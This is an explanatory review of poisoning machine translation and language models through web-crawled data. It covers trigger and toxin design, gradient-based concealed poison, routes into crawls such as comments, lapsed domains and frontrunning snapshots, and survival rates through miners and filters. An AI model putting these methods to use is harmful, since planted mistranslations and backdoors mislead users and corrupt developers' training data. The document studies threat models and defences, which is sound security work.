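# Poisoning machine translation through web-crawled training data: threat models and attacker capabilities

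## What does it mean to poison a translation system through the web?

Machine translation systems learn from examples, many of which developers collect automatically from public web pages. An attacker poisons such a system by placing false examples among the true ones, so that the trained system makes an error the attacker chose. The attacker can do this without access to the developer's computers by putting the false examples on web pages that the developer's software later collects.

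Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, produced an error of this kind in a German-to-English system. It translated a German question about what the EU was doing to help refugees in Turkey as "What is the EU doing to stop refugees in Turkey?" It also turned a German sentence about four million euros in aid for refugees from the Central African Republic into one about four million to stop refugees. The system still correctly translated a sentence about refugees' human rights and another about helping immigrants. Only the combination of "help" and "refugees" triggered the error, so a tester who tried either word alone would have missed it. Xu and colleagues added the false examples directly to the training data in these experiments, and tested separately whether web pages could carry such examples into it.

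The German phrase is the trigger, the source words whose translation the attacker wants to change. Xu and colleagues used several versions of it, with different inflections and word orders. "Stop" is the toxin, the wrong word that the attacker wants in the output. A toxin can replace a correct word, as here, or be added to one, as in a second attack that made the system translate the German words for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant". A poison instance is a training example altered to carry the mistranslation, in this case a German sentence about helping refugees paired with an English sentence about stopping them. A clean instance contains the same trigger and translates it correctly. A collision occurs when the training data contain both clean and poison instances of one trigger, which gives the system contradictory evidence about what the phrase means.

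The attack success rate is the share of test sentences containing the trigger whose translation shows the intended error. Xu and colleagues had 256 test sentences for the refugee phrase, so 64 translations with "stop refugees" would be a rate of 25 per cent. They counted only the exact malicious wording, so a translation that garbled the phrase in some other way counted as a failed attack, even though it was still a bad translation. Because every test sentence contains the trigger, the rate does not measure how often ordinary users would meet the error.

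BLEU, the usual score of translation quality, is a poor detector of such errors. It compares the output with a reference translation. Let p₁ be the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference, and most papers multiply the result by 100. Take "What is the EU doing to help refugees in Turkey?" as the reference and count the question mark as a word. The output with "stop" in place of "help" matches 10 of 11 single words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 runs of four, for a BLEU of about 70. A harmless variant, "What does the EU do to help refugees in Turkey?", gets only about 53. Developers normally compute BLEU over thousands of sentences, among which one wrong word disappears. On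 general test sentences Xu and colleagues found roughly the same BLEU with and without poisoning.

Poisoning plants a fault in a translation system before it reaches its users. Anyone who then types a normal, well-formed German sentence containing the trigger may get the wrong English, and has no reason to suspect it. Other attacks leave the system unchanged and feed it a misleading input. Researchers have long known that typing errors or a few synonym swaps can cause mistranslations, and some attacks search for an input that produces a particular bad output. The attacker must control the input sentence, and usually needs to see the system's internal workings to find one that works.

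### From web page to training pair

Developers normally train translation systems on parallel data, which consists of sentences paired with their translations in another language. Few people publish text in that form, so developers extract it from multilingual websites with a parallel data miner, software that finds, aligns and filters translated sentences in crawled pages. In *ParaCrawl*, Bañón, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe the open-source miner Bitextor and the large collection of sentence pairs they built with it.

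The work begins with crawling, in which a program visits websites and saves copies of their pages. Developers can also start from a public crawl archive. The best known is Common Crawl, run by a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and releases them free in roughly monthly instalments. The archive now exceeds ten petabytes, and the October 2026 instalment holds 2.16 billion pages. Bañón and colleagues used it mainly to find websites with enough text in English and another language to be worth crawling (19,616 sites for German, 438 for Maltese), then crawled those sites themselves. In an exploratory study, they had found only 5 per cent of a collection of useful pages in Common Crawl, though they say its later, larger crawls may have done better.

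Next the miner strips away the page layout and identifies the language of the text. The language labels can be unreliable. In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had native or fluent speakers read samples of a recent collection drawn from 7.2 petabytes of web archives. They estimate that 66 to 75 per cent of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian.

The miner then looks for pages that are translations of each other, typically within a single website. Older versions of Bitextor used bilingual dictionaries and clues such as similar page addresses or shared images. For the ParaCrawl releases, Bañón and colleagues machine-translated the pages in one language and compared the vocabulary of the translations with that of the pages in the other language. An alignment program then splits the matched pages into sentences and pairs the sentences, on the assumption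 that a translated page keeps the order of its original.

These steps favour quantity, and most of the resulting sentence pairs are poor. For German and English, Bañón and colleagues obtained 5.0 billion raw pairs and kept 36.9 million, less than one per cent. Simple rules can remove pairs whose lengths differ greatly or whose numbers don't match. A scoring program then estimates how likely the two sentences are to be translations of each other, and the miner discards pairs that score below a set threshold. The miner also removes duplicates, so that a sentence repeated across a thousand pages is not counted a thousand times.

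Training uses the surviving sentence pairs to adjust the system's parameters, θ, step by step so as to raise P(y | x; θ), the probability of each target sentence y given its source sentence x. This objective treats every pair as a correct translation, so a German sentence about helping refugees paired with an English sentence about stopping them changes the parameters in the same way as any other pair.

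Developers put up with all this because mined data improve translation. When Bañón and colleagues added ParaCrawl to the standard training sets of a research competition, BLEU rose from 31.2 to 34.0 for German to English, and from 30.2 to 35.7 for Romanian to English, where the standard set held only 0.6 million pairs. Other groups have built similar collections. For English and Japanese, *JParaCrawl* (2019) reports crawling 100,000 web domains and mining over 27 million pairs, of which about 8.7 million remained after filtering, some still noisy. El-Kishky and Chaudhary (2020), in *CCAligned*, released matched web pages in many languages, from which others can mine sentences. ParaCrawl itself has grown, and its ninth version has about 278 million cleaned lines for English and German, out of nearly ten billion raw ones, according to *Recovering document annotations for sentence-level bitext*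 (2024). Oepen and colleagues, who also used Bitextor, extracted some 1.1 billion pairs linking English with 28 European languages, from about 350,000 for Norwegian Nynorsk to over 120 million for Danish.

Web-crawled training data already contains many accidental errors. Bañón and colleagues list text fragments, sentences in the wrong language, bad or machine-made translations, and sentences paired with the wrong partner. These errors can damage a system, but they are scattered across different phrases, so no particular error appears often. An attacker repeats a single error across many pairs. Each pair may also be fluent and correctly aligned, with only a word or two wrong, whereas filters are designed to catch pairs that do not match at all. Xu and colleagues point out that the usual miners do not check whether a page's content is malicious. In their small trial, Bitextor accepted up to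 48 per cent of the planted pairs.

### Web text that nobody has paired

Attackers can poison monolingual data as well as parallel data. Developers also train on this text, which is in one language without translations, and the web has far more of it. The usual method is back-translation. For example, a developer who wants a better German-to-English system and has plenty of English text can use a second system to translate that text into German. The developer then adds the sentence pairs to the training data, with the machine-made German as the source and the original English as the target. Mistakes in the German do limited harm because the German-to-English system learns to produce only the English, which the developer took from the web unchanged.

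That makes the English text worth attacking. In *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who publishes only English sentences with an insult attached to a name, hoping the system will then translate a German sentence about Albert Einstein into an English one about "reprobate Albert Einstein". They consider this more practical than planting sentence pairs, partly because collections such as Common Crawl include blogs and other user-written text. However, if the English-to-German system translates "reprobate" faithfully, the resulting pair is a correct translation and teaches little that is false, so the attack is most effective when the German translation omits the insult.

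Back-translation predates large language models, the general-purpose text generators that now do much translation work, but it is still used. Bathla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, applied it to language models with 3 billion parameters. In tests on Odia and Swahili with only 1,000 sentence pairs, back-translation beat further training on monolingual text by 7.7 to 16.4 points on XCOMET-XXL, a quality score computed by a neural network. Across five low-resource languages, which have little usable training text, it raised the score for translation into the language by 16 to 173 per cent over training on the sentence pairs alone. Developers who work on such languages therefore still have good reason to back-translate web text.

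Language models open a third way in. Developers first pre-train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64 per cent of 47 large language models published between 2019 and 2023 had been trained on filtered versions of its archive. A model can encounter sentence pairs at this stage even if nobody supplies them deliberately, for example on a page that lists a holiday flat in both French and English. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports small amounts of parallel data in the ordinary web text used to pre-train a model in nine languages, although none was added on purpose.

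Those stray translations strongly affect how well a model translates. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on web text in English and either French, German or Spanish. About 2 per cent of the documents contained two languages. When they removed these, average BLEU fell from 22.3 to 9.8, while performance on reasoning tasks hardly changed. They then put back only the pages whose two languages translated each other, and BLEU recovered to 20.2. These pages made up about 14 per cent of the bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the whole corpus. Putting back only pages that mixed languages without translating, such as forum posts, raised BLEU to just 12.4. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) similarly found that models more often translated a word correctly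 if it had appeared near its translation in the training text.

A language model's skill at translation seems to depend on a small share of bilingual pages, which reach it without a miner having to match or align them. This might help an attacker, but the evidence is limited. Shao and colleagues removed every bilingual document at once, so their results are weak evidence about whether altering a handful of pages could change the translation of one phrase, and their models are small by current standards. An attack is also harder because outsiders cannot simply publish on most of the sites that supply the useful pages. Among the 50 largest sources of English–French bilingual text, the translated pages came mainly from academic repositories, followed by dictionaries and travel sites, then technical documentation. Sites where anyone can post supplied mainly mixed-language text, which did little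 for translation.

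## What must an attacker know and control?

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For an attack through the web, the threat model should also cover timing, because a page that goes online after a crawl cannot affect a system trained on that crawl.

In four laboratory studies of poisoned translation, the attacker has quite different powers. Xu and colleagues used false sentence pairs, and Wang and colleagues (2021) used English text meant for back-translation. *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) poisoned one language pair in a multilingual system to cause mistranslations in another. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used computer-optimised training examples to make a system translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee".

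### What the attacker wants

In all four studies, the attacker wants to cause one chosen mistranslation without changing other translations, because a visible drop in quality would give the developer a reason to inspect the data.

Another attacker might only want to make the system worse. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models can be poisoned through website comments. It considers an attacker who makes a model answer certain phrases with nonsense, so that users get no useful reply on those subjects. None of the four translation studies tests poisoning meant to cause general damage.

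*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) reports that some researchers call an attack stealthy when its examples are hard to detect, and others when it alters only a small share of the data. For translation, it helps to ask separately whether the poison instances look like ordinary sentence pairs and whether the trained system passes its tests. In one attack by Wang and colleagues (2024), which put Indonesian–English sentences into Malay–Javanese training data, a language filter removed about half of the poison instances. When the instances stayed in, BLEU for Malay to Javanese fell from 16.0 to 11.2, but the average over the system's language pairs stayed at 20.6. A developer who checked only the average would have missed the drop.

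### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker cannot see the system's architecture, parameters or training procedure. Anyone outside a commercial provider is normally in this position, and Xu and colleagues assume it throughout. Their attacker does know that the developer trains on sentence pairs and takes some of them from the web. The attack worked on all three types of translation system they tried, which suggests that it doesn't depend on the architecture.

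How often the trigger already occurs in the training data matters more, because clean instances counteract the poison ones. The German words for "immigrant" appeared in 33 of the 196,900 sentence pairs in Xu and colleagues' small training set and in 9,868 of the 29.6 million in their large one. An attacker who knew these figures could set the number of poison instances accordingly. An outsider can count occurrences in public collections but can only guess how many are in a provider's private data.

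Knowing the filters would also help an attacker. Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run the filtering tools that developers have released publicly. This is reasonable, and an attacker could likewise run an open-source miner such as Bitextor. Developers who publish their data sources and tools therefore tell attackers more than those who keep them private, though Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker would gain from this. An attacker targeting a private pipeline doesn't know which filters the developer runs or how strict they are.

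An attacker who relies on back-translation may also need to know about the reverse model, which translates the planted English text into German. The simple attack that Wang and colleagues (2021) describe requires no such knowledge. Their more effective attack uses only sentences in which the reverse model drops the insult, so the attacker has to predict how that model will translate each sentence. They point out that a commercial provider usually offers both directions to the public, so the attacker may be able to use the provider's own English-to-German service, or something close to it. Otherwise, another strong commercial translator worked almost as well in their tests.

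Attackers also differ in how they can test an attack before using it. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, and so can test the attack on it. A black-box attacker doesn't know the procedure and can test only on a substitute for it.

### What the attacker can change, and when

The weakest attacker controls only their own website. They can publish matching pages in two languages for a parallel data miner to pair, but they can't make a crawler visit the site. Xu and colleagues consider this kind of attacker.

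Other attackers add text to pages that belong to someone else, for example in a comment section or on Wikipedia. They can reach established sites this way, but they control only a small part of the page, and the site's owner may delete their text. A comment in one language does little to poison parallel data unless its translation appears where the miner searches. It is more useful for attacking monolingual data or a language model.

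An attacker with a little money can take over a source that developers already use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attacker who buys expired domains that a dataset still links to and replaces their content. People who download the dataset after that get different content from what was there when it was indexed. This is called split-view poisoning.

Wallace and colleagues note that companies also often train on what users do, such as marking an email as spam, and that attackers have already used crude poisoning against Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's Tay chatbot. A translation provider that learned from users' corrections would face a similar risk, but none of the four translation studies tests poisoning through corrections.

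An insider at the developer has by far the strongest position and can write poison instances directly into the training data or alter the training itself. Fendley and colleagues call the latter model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning, in which the victim trains the model normally on bad data. An outside supplier of an already trained system could do either. An attacker who intercepts a download, a possibility Wang and colleagues raised in 2021, could also change the data without having to get past the crawler and the miner, but only for the developer who downloads that copy.

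Most outsiders have little control over when their text is collected. It must be online when the crawler comes, and they may not know when that will be or which crawl a developer will use. Scheduled snapshots are an exception. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes frontrunning poisoning, in which the attacker edits a public page just before a snapshot, so the snapshot keeps the edit even if someone soon reverts it.

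Timing also affects how many clean instances of a term the planted text has to outweigh. Xu and colleagues mention new terms such as "COVID-19" and the names of rising politicians, which have few or no clean instances in existing data. An attacker who publishes before ordinary coverage builds up would need fewer poison instances. The stage of training at which the text is used also matters. Developers often pre-train a system on one dataset and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on another, usually for a particular use. In Xu and colleagues' tests, clean fine-tuning almost wiped out poison from pre-training, and an outsider can't choose the stage at which a developer uses a web page.

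The table compares what the four studies assume. None of them models when the text would have to go online.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can reach | Where the researchers put the poison instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | That the system trains on web-mined sentence pairs; perhaps an estimate of the clean instances | Web pages that the developer may crawl | Parallel training data; in a separate trial, web pages given to a miner |
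| Wang and colleagues (2021) | That the developer back-translates web text; for the stronger attack, the reverse model or a stand-in | Web text such as blogs; possibly corpus downloads | Monolingual corpus |
| Wang and colleagues (2024) | Which languages share one system | Online text that the developer may mine for a low-resource language pair | Malay–Javanese training data |
| Wallace and colleagues | The architecture and the training data, but not the parameters | A small part of the training set | Parallel training data |

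### An attacker who can use gradients

A developer who suspects an attack could search the training data for the mistranslated trigger phrase and delete the poisoned examples that contain it. To evade such a search, Wallace and colleagues looked for poisoned examples that do not contain the trigger phrase but still teach the system to mistranslate it.

This is an optimisation problem with one training problem inside another. Let D be the clean training data and P the set of poison instances. The developer chooses the parameters θ that minimise the training loss, a measure of how badly the system predicts its training examples:

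θ*(P) = argmin_θ L_train(D ∪ P; θ).

The attacker chooses P so that the resulting system does well on the attacker's own measure:

min_P L_adv(A; θ*(P)).

Here A is a set of sentences that contain the trigger, each paired with the desired mistranslation. For translation, L_adv measures only the words that translate the trigger, not the rest of the sentence, and is low when the system gives a high probability to "hot coffee" where the German sentence has "iced coffee".

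An exact solution would require training a new system for every candidate set of poison instances. Wallace and colleagues replace the whole of training with a single small step,

θ′ = θ − η ∇_θ L_train(D ∪ P; θ),

where η is the size of the step and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. They then calculate how L_adv(A; θ′) would change if they altered the text of a poison instance. Text can't change gradually, so the search replaces one word or word fragment at a time and keeps the replacement that helps the attack most. It begins with sentences that contain the trigger and continues until none of the trigger remains.

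An attacker can calculate the poison using the parameters of their own models instead of the victim's. Wallace and colleagues used several unpoisoned models, trained from different random starting points and stopped at different times, and then tested the poison on newly trained systems. Xu and colleagues call this attack white-box and say that it requires the model's parameters, which overstates what the attacker needs. The assumptions are still strong, because the stand-in models have the same architecture as the victim and the method uses the victim's clean training data. Wallace and colleagues argue that an attacker could guess the architecture, since most translation systems used the Transformer design, but concede that attacking a real product would take some knowledge of both architecture and data.

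In the first experiment, the target was a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. After training with 50 poison instances that never mentioned the latest James Bond film, it labelled 49 per cent of negative sentences about the film as positive, compared with 100 per cent when the instances did mention it. A language model was harder to poison. After 150 instances without the phrase "Apple iPhone", nearly 20 per cent of the texts it generated about the iPhone were negative.

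Translation was the hardest case, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to the close match between the words of a sentence and those of its translation. They trained a German-to-English system on 160,239 sentence pairs and tried to make it turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee" and "beef burger" into "fish burger". For each phrase they wrote 36 German test sentences and counted a success only if the exact wrong phrase appeared. They also had to relax their rule on which words the poison instances could contain, allowing "coffee" and "burger" but not "iced", "hot", "beef" or "fish". One instance paired the invented German word "abgrabaffee" with "home coffee".

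These instances began to work only when there were more than 50 of them. With 150, or 0.09 per cent of the training pairs, the success rate for iced coffee rose above 40 per cent, or at least 15 of the 36 test sentences. The plain method of writing sentence pairs with "iced coffee" in the German and "hot coffee" in the English did far better, reaching a success rate of 100 per cent with anything over 30 pairs.

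In translation, access to gradients helped the attacker hide the poison instances but made the attack weaker. An attacker who doesn't expect the developer to search for the trigger therefore has no reason to use gradients, and the method without them requires no knowledge of the architecture.

It is also doubtful that the concealed instances would survive being collected from the web. Wallace and colleagues reached 150 instances by repeating examples, and parallel data miners remove duplicates. Many of the examples are also not fluent, so a filter might reject them, though nobody in these studies ran them through a miner.

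The researchers tried two ways of finding the hidden examples in the film-review classifier's training data. They first ranked the training examples by how improbable a language model rated the text, and had to inspect 622 to find 18 of the 50 poison examples. They then looked for training examples that the classifier represented internally in much the same way as the misclassified sentences. This method found 42 of the 50 after 1,555 inspections, but it works only if the developer already has some of the misclassified sentences. Stopping the classifier's training earlier than usual also weakened the attack, but somewhat reduced its accuracy.

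### What "black-box" leaves unproved

The label "black-box" describes only what the attacker can see. In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, and in both studies by Wang and colleagues, the researchers added the poison instances to the training data themselves. This requires an insider's access to the data, although the threat model assumes an outsider with a website.

Adding an exact number of poison instances to the training data allows researchers to measure how success depends on that number, without putting false text on the public web. But each success rate applies only if that many instances reach the training data. A real attacker can't set that number, and doesn't learn whether the attack worked until the developer releases the system.

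Xu and colleagues ran poisoned pages through a miner, but they assumed that a crawler had already collected the pages. They defend this assumption by noting that Common Crawl often archives blogs and other sites where people publish their own text. That makes a successful crawl plausible, but it doesn't show how likely one is for a new bilingual blog.

The gap is wider in the 2021 study by Wang and colleagues. They inserted the poison into a corpus of news sentences, and an outsider would have more trouble publishing in a news outlet than on a blog. They list several ways an attacker might reach a monolingual corpus but did not test them.

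### From published text to training data

Any attack that plants sentence pairs on the web has to complete a series of steps, which give a simple formula:

instances in training = instances published × P(crawled) × P(aligned) × P(passes filters) × P(kept in the final mix).

Each P is the share of instances that get through a step, out of those that got through the step before. Because the shares multiply, one very small share is enough to stop the attack. The result is an average. If an attacker puts 1,000 instances on one page that has a one-in-ten chance of entering the crawl, the formula gives 100, but nine times out of ten the true number is zero.

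None of these studies measured P(crawled) for newly published pages. Only Xu and colleagues measured both of the next two shares, alignment and filtering, and they reported them together. Bitextor accepted an average of 35.2 per cent of their poison instances, against 42.3 per cent of comparable clean ones. In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured part of the filtering by scoring already aligned sentence pairs with two common tools and discarding the worst fifth. Between 51 and nearly 100 per cent of the poison instances remained, depending on the attack and the tool, but a real filter may be stricter.

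P(kept in the final mix) depends on choices that providers rarely publish, such as how much of the mined data to use and how much weight to give each source. Xu and colleagues note, for instance, that developers usually give back-translated text less weight than parallel data.

For monolingual text, P(aligned) drops out of the formula because no miner has to align the text with a translation. For the stronger attack, the formula instead uses the share of sentences in which the reverse model omits the toxin.

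Graf and colleagues worked out a similar chain for comments and language models:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes filters).

The researchers found comment systems on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then replaced real comments with their own text in saved copies of the pages, without posting anything online, and 71.9 per cent of the replacements survived text extraction. The filters kept 5.5 per cent of the pages that remained. The chance that a page picked at random would pass all three stages is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent. For an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections, the chance would be about 4 per cent, because only the last two factors would apply.

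These figures don't transfer directly to translation. Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so their estimate also leaves out the chance that a crawler visits a given page. A site with a comment system may still reject or remove a stranger's comment. The study also used a single filtering pipeline, built for English. Its English-language filter alone rejected about 60 per cent of the pages that reached it, and a developer collecting text in two languages would have to filter differently.

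## Can an attacker get text into the crawls?

The four translation studies assumed that a crawler would fetch the attacker's text, but this depends largely on where the text is hosted. Most measurements of the possible routes into the crawls come from research on language models and image datasets, so they apply to translation only where developers collect translation training data in a similar way.

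### A new website

Common Crawl captures only a tiny part of the web. Allison (2025) asked on its public mailing list, in the thread *CC as % of the web?*, what share of the open web the archive covers. Henry Thompson replied "0%, to quite a few decimal places", because the open web is now practically unbounded. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told the Mozilla Foundation (2024) that the share is "very, very small".

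Those answers are based on page counts, and a single website can generate unlimited pages. The odds look better by domain. In February 2026, Common Crawl captured pages from 37.1 million registered domains (names such as example.org). Its map of links between websites that winter contains 134.2 million domains, so about 28 per cent of the mapped domains were in that month's crawl. This is only a rough guide to a new website's chances, because some of the missing domains may be dead or closed to crawlers, and a site that nobody links to may not be on the map.

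Each crawl starts from a list of addresses, which Common Crawl calls seeds. After Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, asked how it chooses them, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that it samples addresses from each registered domain and sets the size of the sample by the domain's rank for harmonic centrality. This measures how close a domain is to all the others when one follows links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines it for a domain v as

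H(v) = Σ 1/d(v, u), summed over every other domain u,

where d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest path that leads to v from u. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score and a domain two links away adds 1/2. A domain with no path to v adds nothing, so a new website without incoming links scores zero.

Spammers have long built networks of websites that link to one another to raise a site's rank. Common Crawl notes that such networks can inflate PageRank, an older measure based on how many important sites link to a page, and that harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate this way. The formula suggests that this is because each artificial website adds at most 1 to a domain's harmonic centrality, while a domain close to most of the web gets contributions from many millions of others.

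Common Crawl says its crawler makes fewer visits to sites with a low score. A participant in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* explains that the crawler also follows some of the links in sitemaps (files in which a website lists its own pages), but only for "important" domains. The February 2026 crawl held an average of about 57 pages per domain. Common Crawl points out that even famous sites supply fewer pages than their rank would suggest, because the crawler follows owners' instructions to stay away and is designed not to overload their servers.

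Once the crawler knows of a site, new pages have an advantage. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler revisits unchanging pages less and less often, which leaves more room for newly discovered pages and pages that change often. Allison counted about 1 billion additions among the 2.6 billion pages in the February 2025 crawl. The figures don't separate new websites from new pages on established ones.

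For parallel data, the crawler has to collect both a page and its translation. To be chosen for ParaCrawl's own crawl, a new bilingual site would also have needed enough text in both languages in the Common Crawl archive.

A site in a less common language may be easier to get crawled, because Common Crawl's Web Languages project takes links from volunteers and adds them to the crawl's seeds. In 2025 Common Crawl asked native speakers of certain languages to check the links' quality. How well this safeguard works depends on whether anyone who reads the language responds.

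### Comments on other people's pages

A comment on an established website doesn't need to attract a crawler. Graf and colleagues call the method behind their estimate of 0.13 per cent HALFLIFE. They applied it to pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, using planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words and the filters of Dolma 3, a public English corpus for training language models. For 100,000 crawled pages, their results look like this:

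| Condition | Share that meets it | Pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment remains in the plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes simple rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The filters keep or drop whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5 per cent, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model reword planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not rise significantly. Removing duplicate pages made no difference either. A parallel data miner would remove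 more of the planted text at this step, because it also removes duplicate sentences.

The estimate is probably too high for a real attacker. The 3.4 per cent counts all pages on which the researchers detected comments, whether or not a stranger could add another. In a separate tally by platform, WordPress accounted for 85 per cent of pages with comments, and about 23 per cent of all pages with comments had a form that required no account. If that share is right, an attacker without accounts would reach about 0.03 per cent of crawled pages instead of 0.13. But the tally is hard to rely on because it includes 372,883 pages with comments, twice as many pages as the researchers report scanning in total. Graf and colleagues also concede that websites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal.

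They compare the 0.13 per cent with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in Common Crawl to poison that much of it. An attacker might instead aim for 250 documents, which Souly and colleagues found in 2025 were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. At 0.13 per cent, the attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. We can't tell from either comparison how many comments it would take to change a translation.

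Graf and colleagues also tested whether comment-like text affects a model once it is in the training data. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with claims that one company was better than a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. When the claims made up 0.001 per cent of the training text, the largest model favoured the attacker's company in 63.7 per cent of test comparisons, against 52.5 per cent for an unpoisoned model. Further training on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour cut the gap from 11.2 points to 2.3. These claims were written as labelled dialogues, which a filter could easily spot. Claims without labels also worked at first, but even at 0.1 per cent of the training text they had no measurable effect on the largest model after the further training.

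Advertisements failed as a way to get an attacker's text into the crawls because text extraction did not capture them. Advertising networks fill many slots on established sites automatically, without the owner approving each one, but Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that load the advertisements. Among more than a million slots on 330,567 pages, 92.9 per cent were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. Graf and colleagues then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts. Three-quarters of the slots now held a frame from another website, whose contents do not become part of the page's own text. The few slots with readable text contained only Google's topic suggestions or stray code. Advertisements should be just as useless against a translation corpus if its crawler extracts text in either of these ways, because the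 failure comes before any step that depends on language.

Some developers add a step that HALFLIFE's 0.13 per cent leaves out, and have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that had already passed the filters, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. What survived depended on the kind of poison:

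| Planted text | Share of pages on which it survived |
|---|---:|
| Random characters, meant to teach a model to answer with nonsense | 1.2% |
| Questions repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| A trigger word attached to unsafe answers | 6.7% |
| Claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

The unsafe answers themselves survived 70 per cent of the time, but without the trigger word they would no longer teach the model to respond to it. A planted insult of the kind that Wang and colleagues (2021) used against back-translation is ordinary language, like the claims about companies, but a model asked for encyclopaedic prose might still drop "reprobate" from a sentence about Einstein. The study did not test this.

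Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before extracting text, or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Developers could also give less weight to pages with open comment forms, and treat text added to a page between crawls as a higher risk. Website owners could require accounts and limit how fast one visitor can post. The paper names no developer that has adopted these measures in response.

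Comments threaten monolingual data and language models more than parallel data, since websites seldom translate what their visitors write.

### Lapsed domains

Developers of large image datasets often publish a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, partly because of copyright and the cost of storage. Each user then downloads the images, so an attacker who buys a lapsed domain can change what later users receive, which is called split-view poisoning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* measured how much of ten datasets such an attack could poison, three of faces and seven of captioned images.

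The researchers checked every domain from two locations in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as available if all the checks found it expired and a registrar offered it for sale. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which pair hundreds of millions of images with captions.

The figures for larger budgets are less consistent. The 2023 version of the paper states that $10,000 would buy control of at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images in each of the ten datasets. The 2024 revision gives the same range for $1,000, but its table gives 0.01 to 0.61 per cent. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but a new dataset could be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.15 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $10,000 in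 total.

People were still downloading these datasets. The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and logged the requests for six months, returning an error message instead of an image. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack.

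To test its effect, they replaced images in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. With 1,000 replacements for each target, the model gave the chosen wrong label to 60 per cent of the target images. A second test, which aimed to make a safety filter reject harmless images, had a 90 per cent success rate. Both tests changed only images. The captions were part of the published list, so a domain's new owner could not have changed the text.

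The defence is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each original image, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the image. The downloader then discards any image that doesn't match its hash. After the researchers warned the maintainers, the maintainers added hashes to six datasets: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

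Checking hashes discards every image that has changed, even harmlessly. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the others had changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing.

### Which translation corpora point to live pages?

Split-view poisoning requires users to fetch the content themselves from addresses that may have changed hands, and parallel corpora are seldom distributed this way. ParaCrawl, JParaCrawl and HPLT are available as files of extracted sentence pairs, so whoever downloads them gets the text that the miner saved, even if the websites have since changed. An attacker could still tamper with the file or the download, but checking one hash for the whole file would reveal that, without the data loss that hash checks cause in image datasets.

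Other corpora refer to archived pages. CCMatrix, a large collection of sentence pairs, was mined from Common Crawl and originally released as references into the archive, with a program to rebuild the sentences. The archive keeps each page as the crawler found it, so an attacker who buys a domain afterwards cannot change the archived text. CCAligned, the collection of matched web pages by El-Kishky and Chaudhary, is also based on Common Crawl. Its users would be exposed only if they used its web addresses to fetch the live pages again.

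The figures for image datasets therefore have little bearing on people who download a finished parallel corpus, but people who build one face a different risk. If ParaCrawl's developers had chosen a bilingual site for its archived text and the site had then changed hands, their crawler would have collected the new owner's text. None of these studies measured how many domains lapse between selection and crawling.

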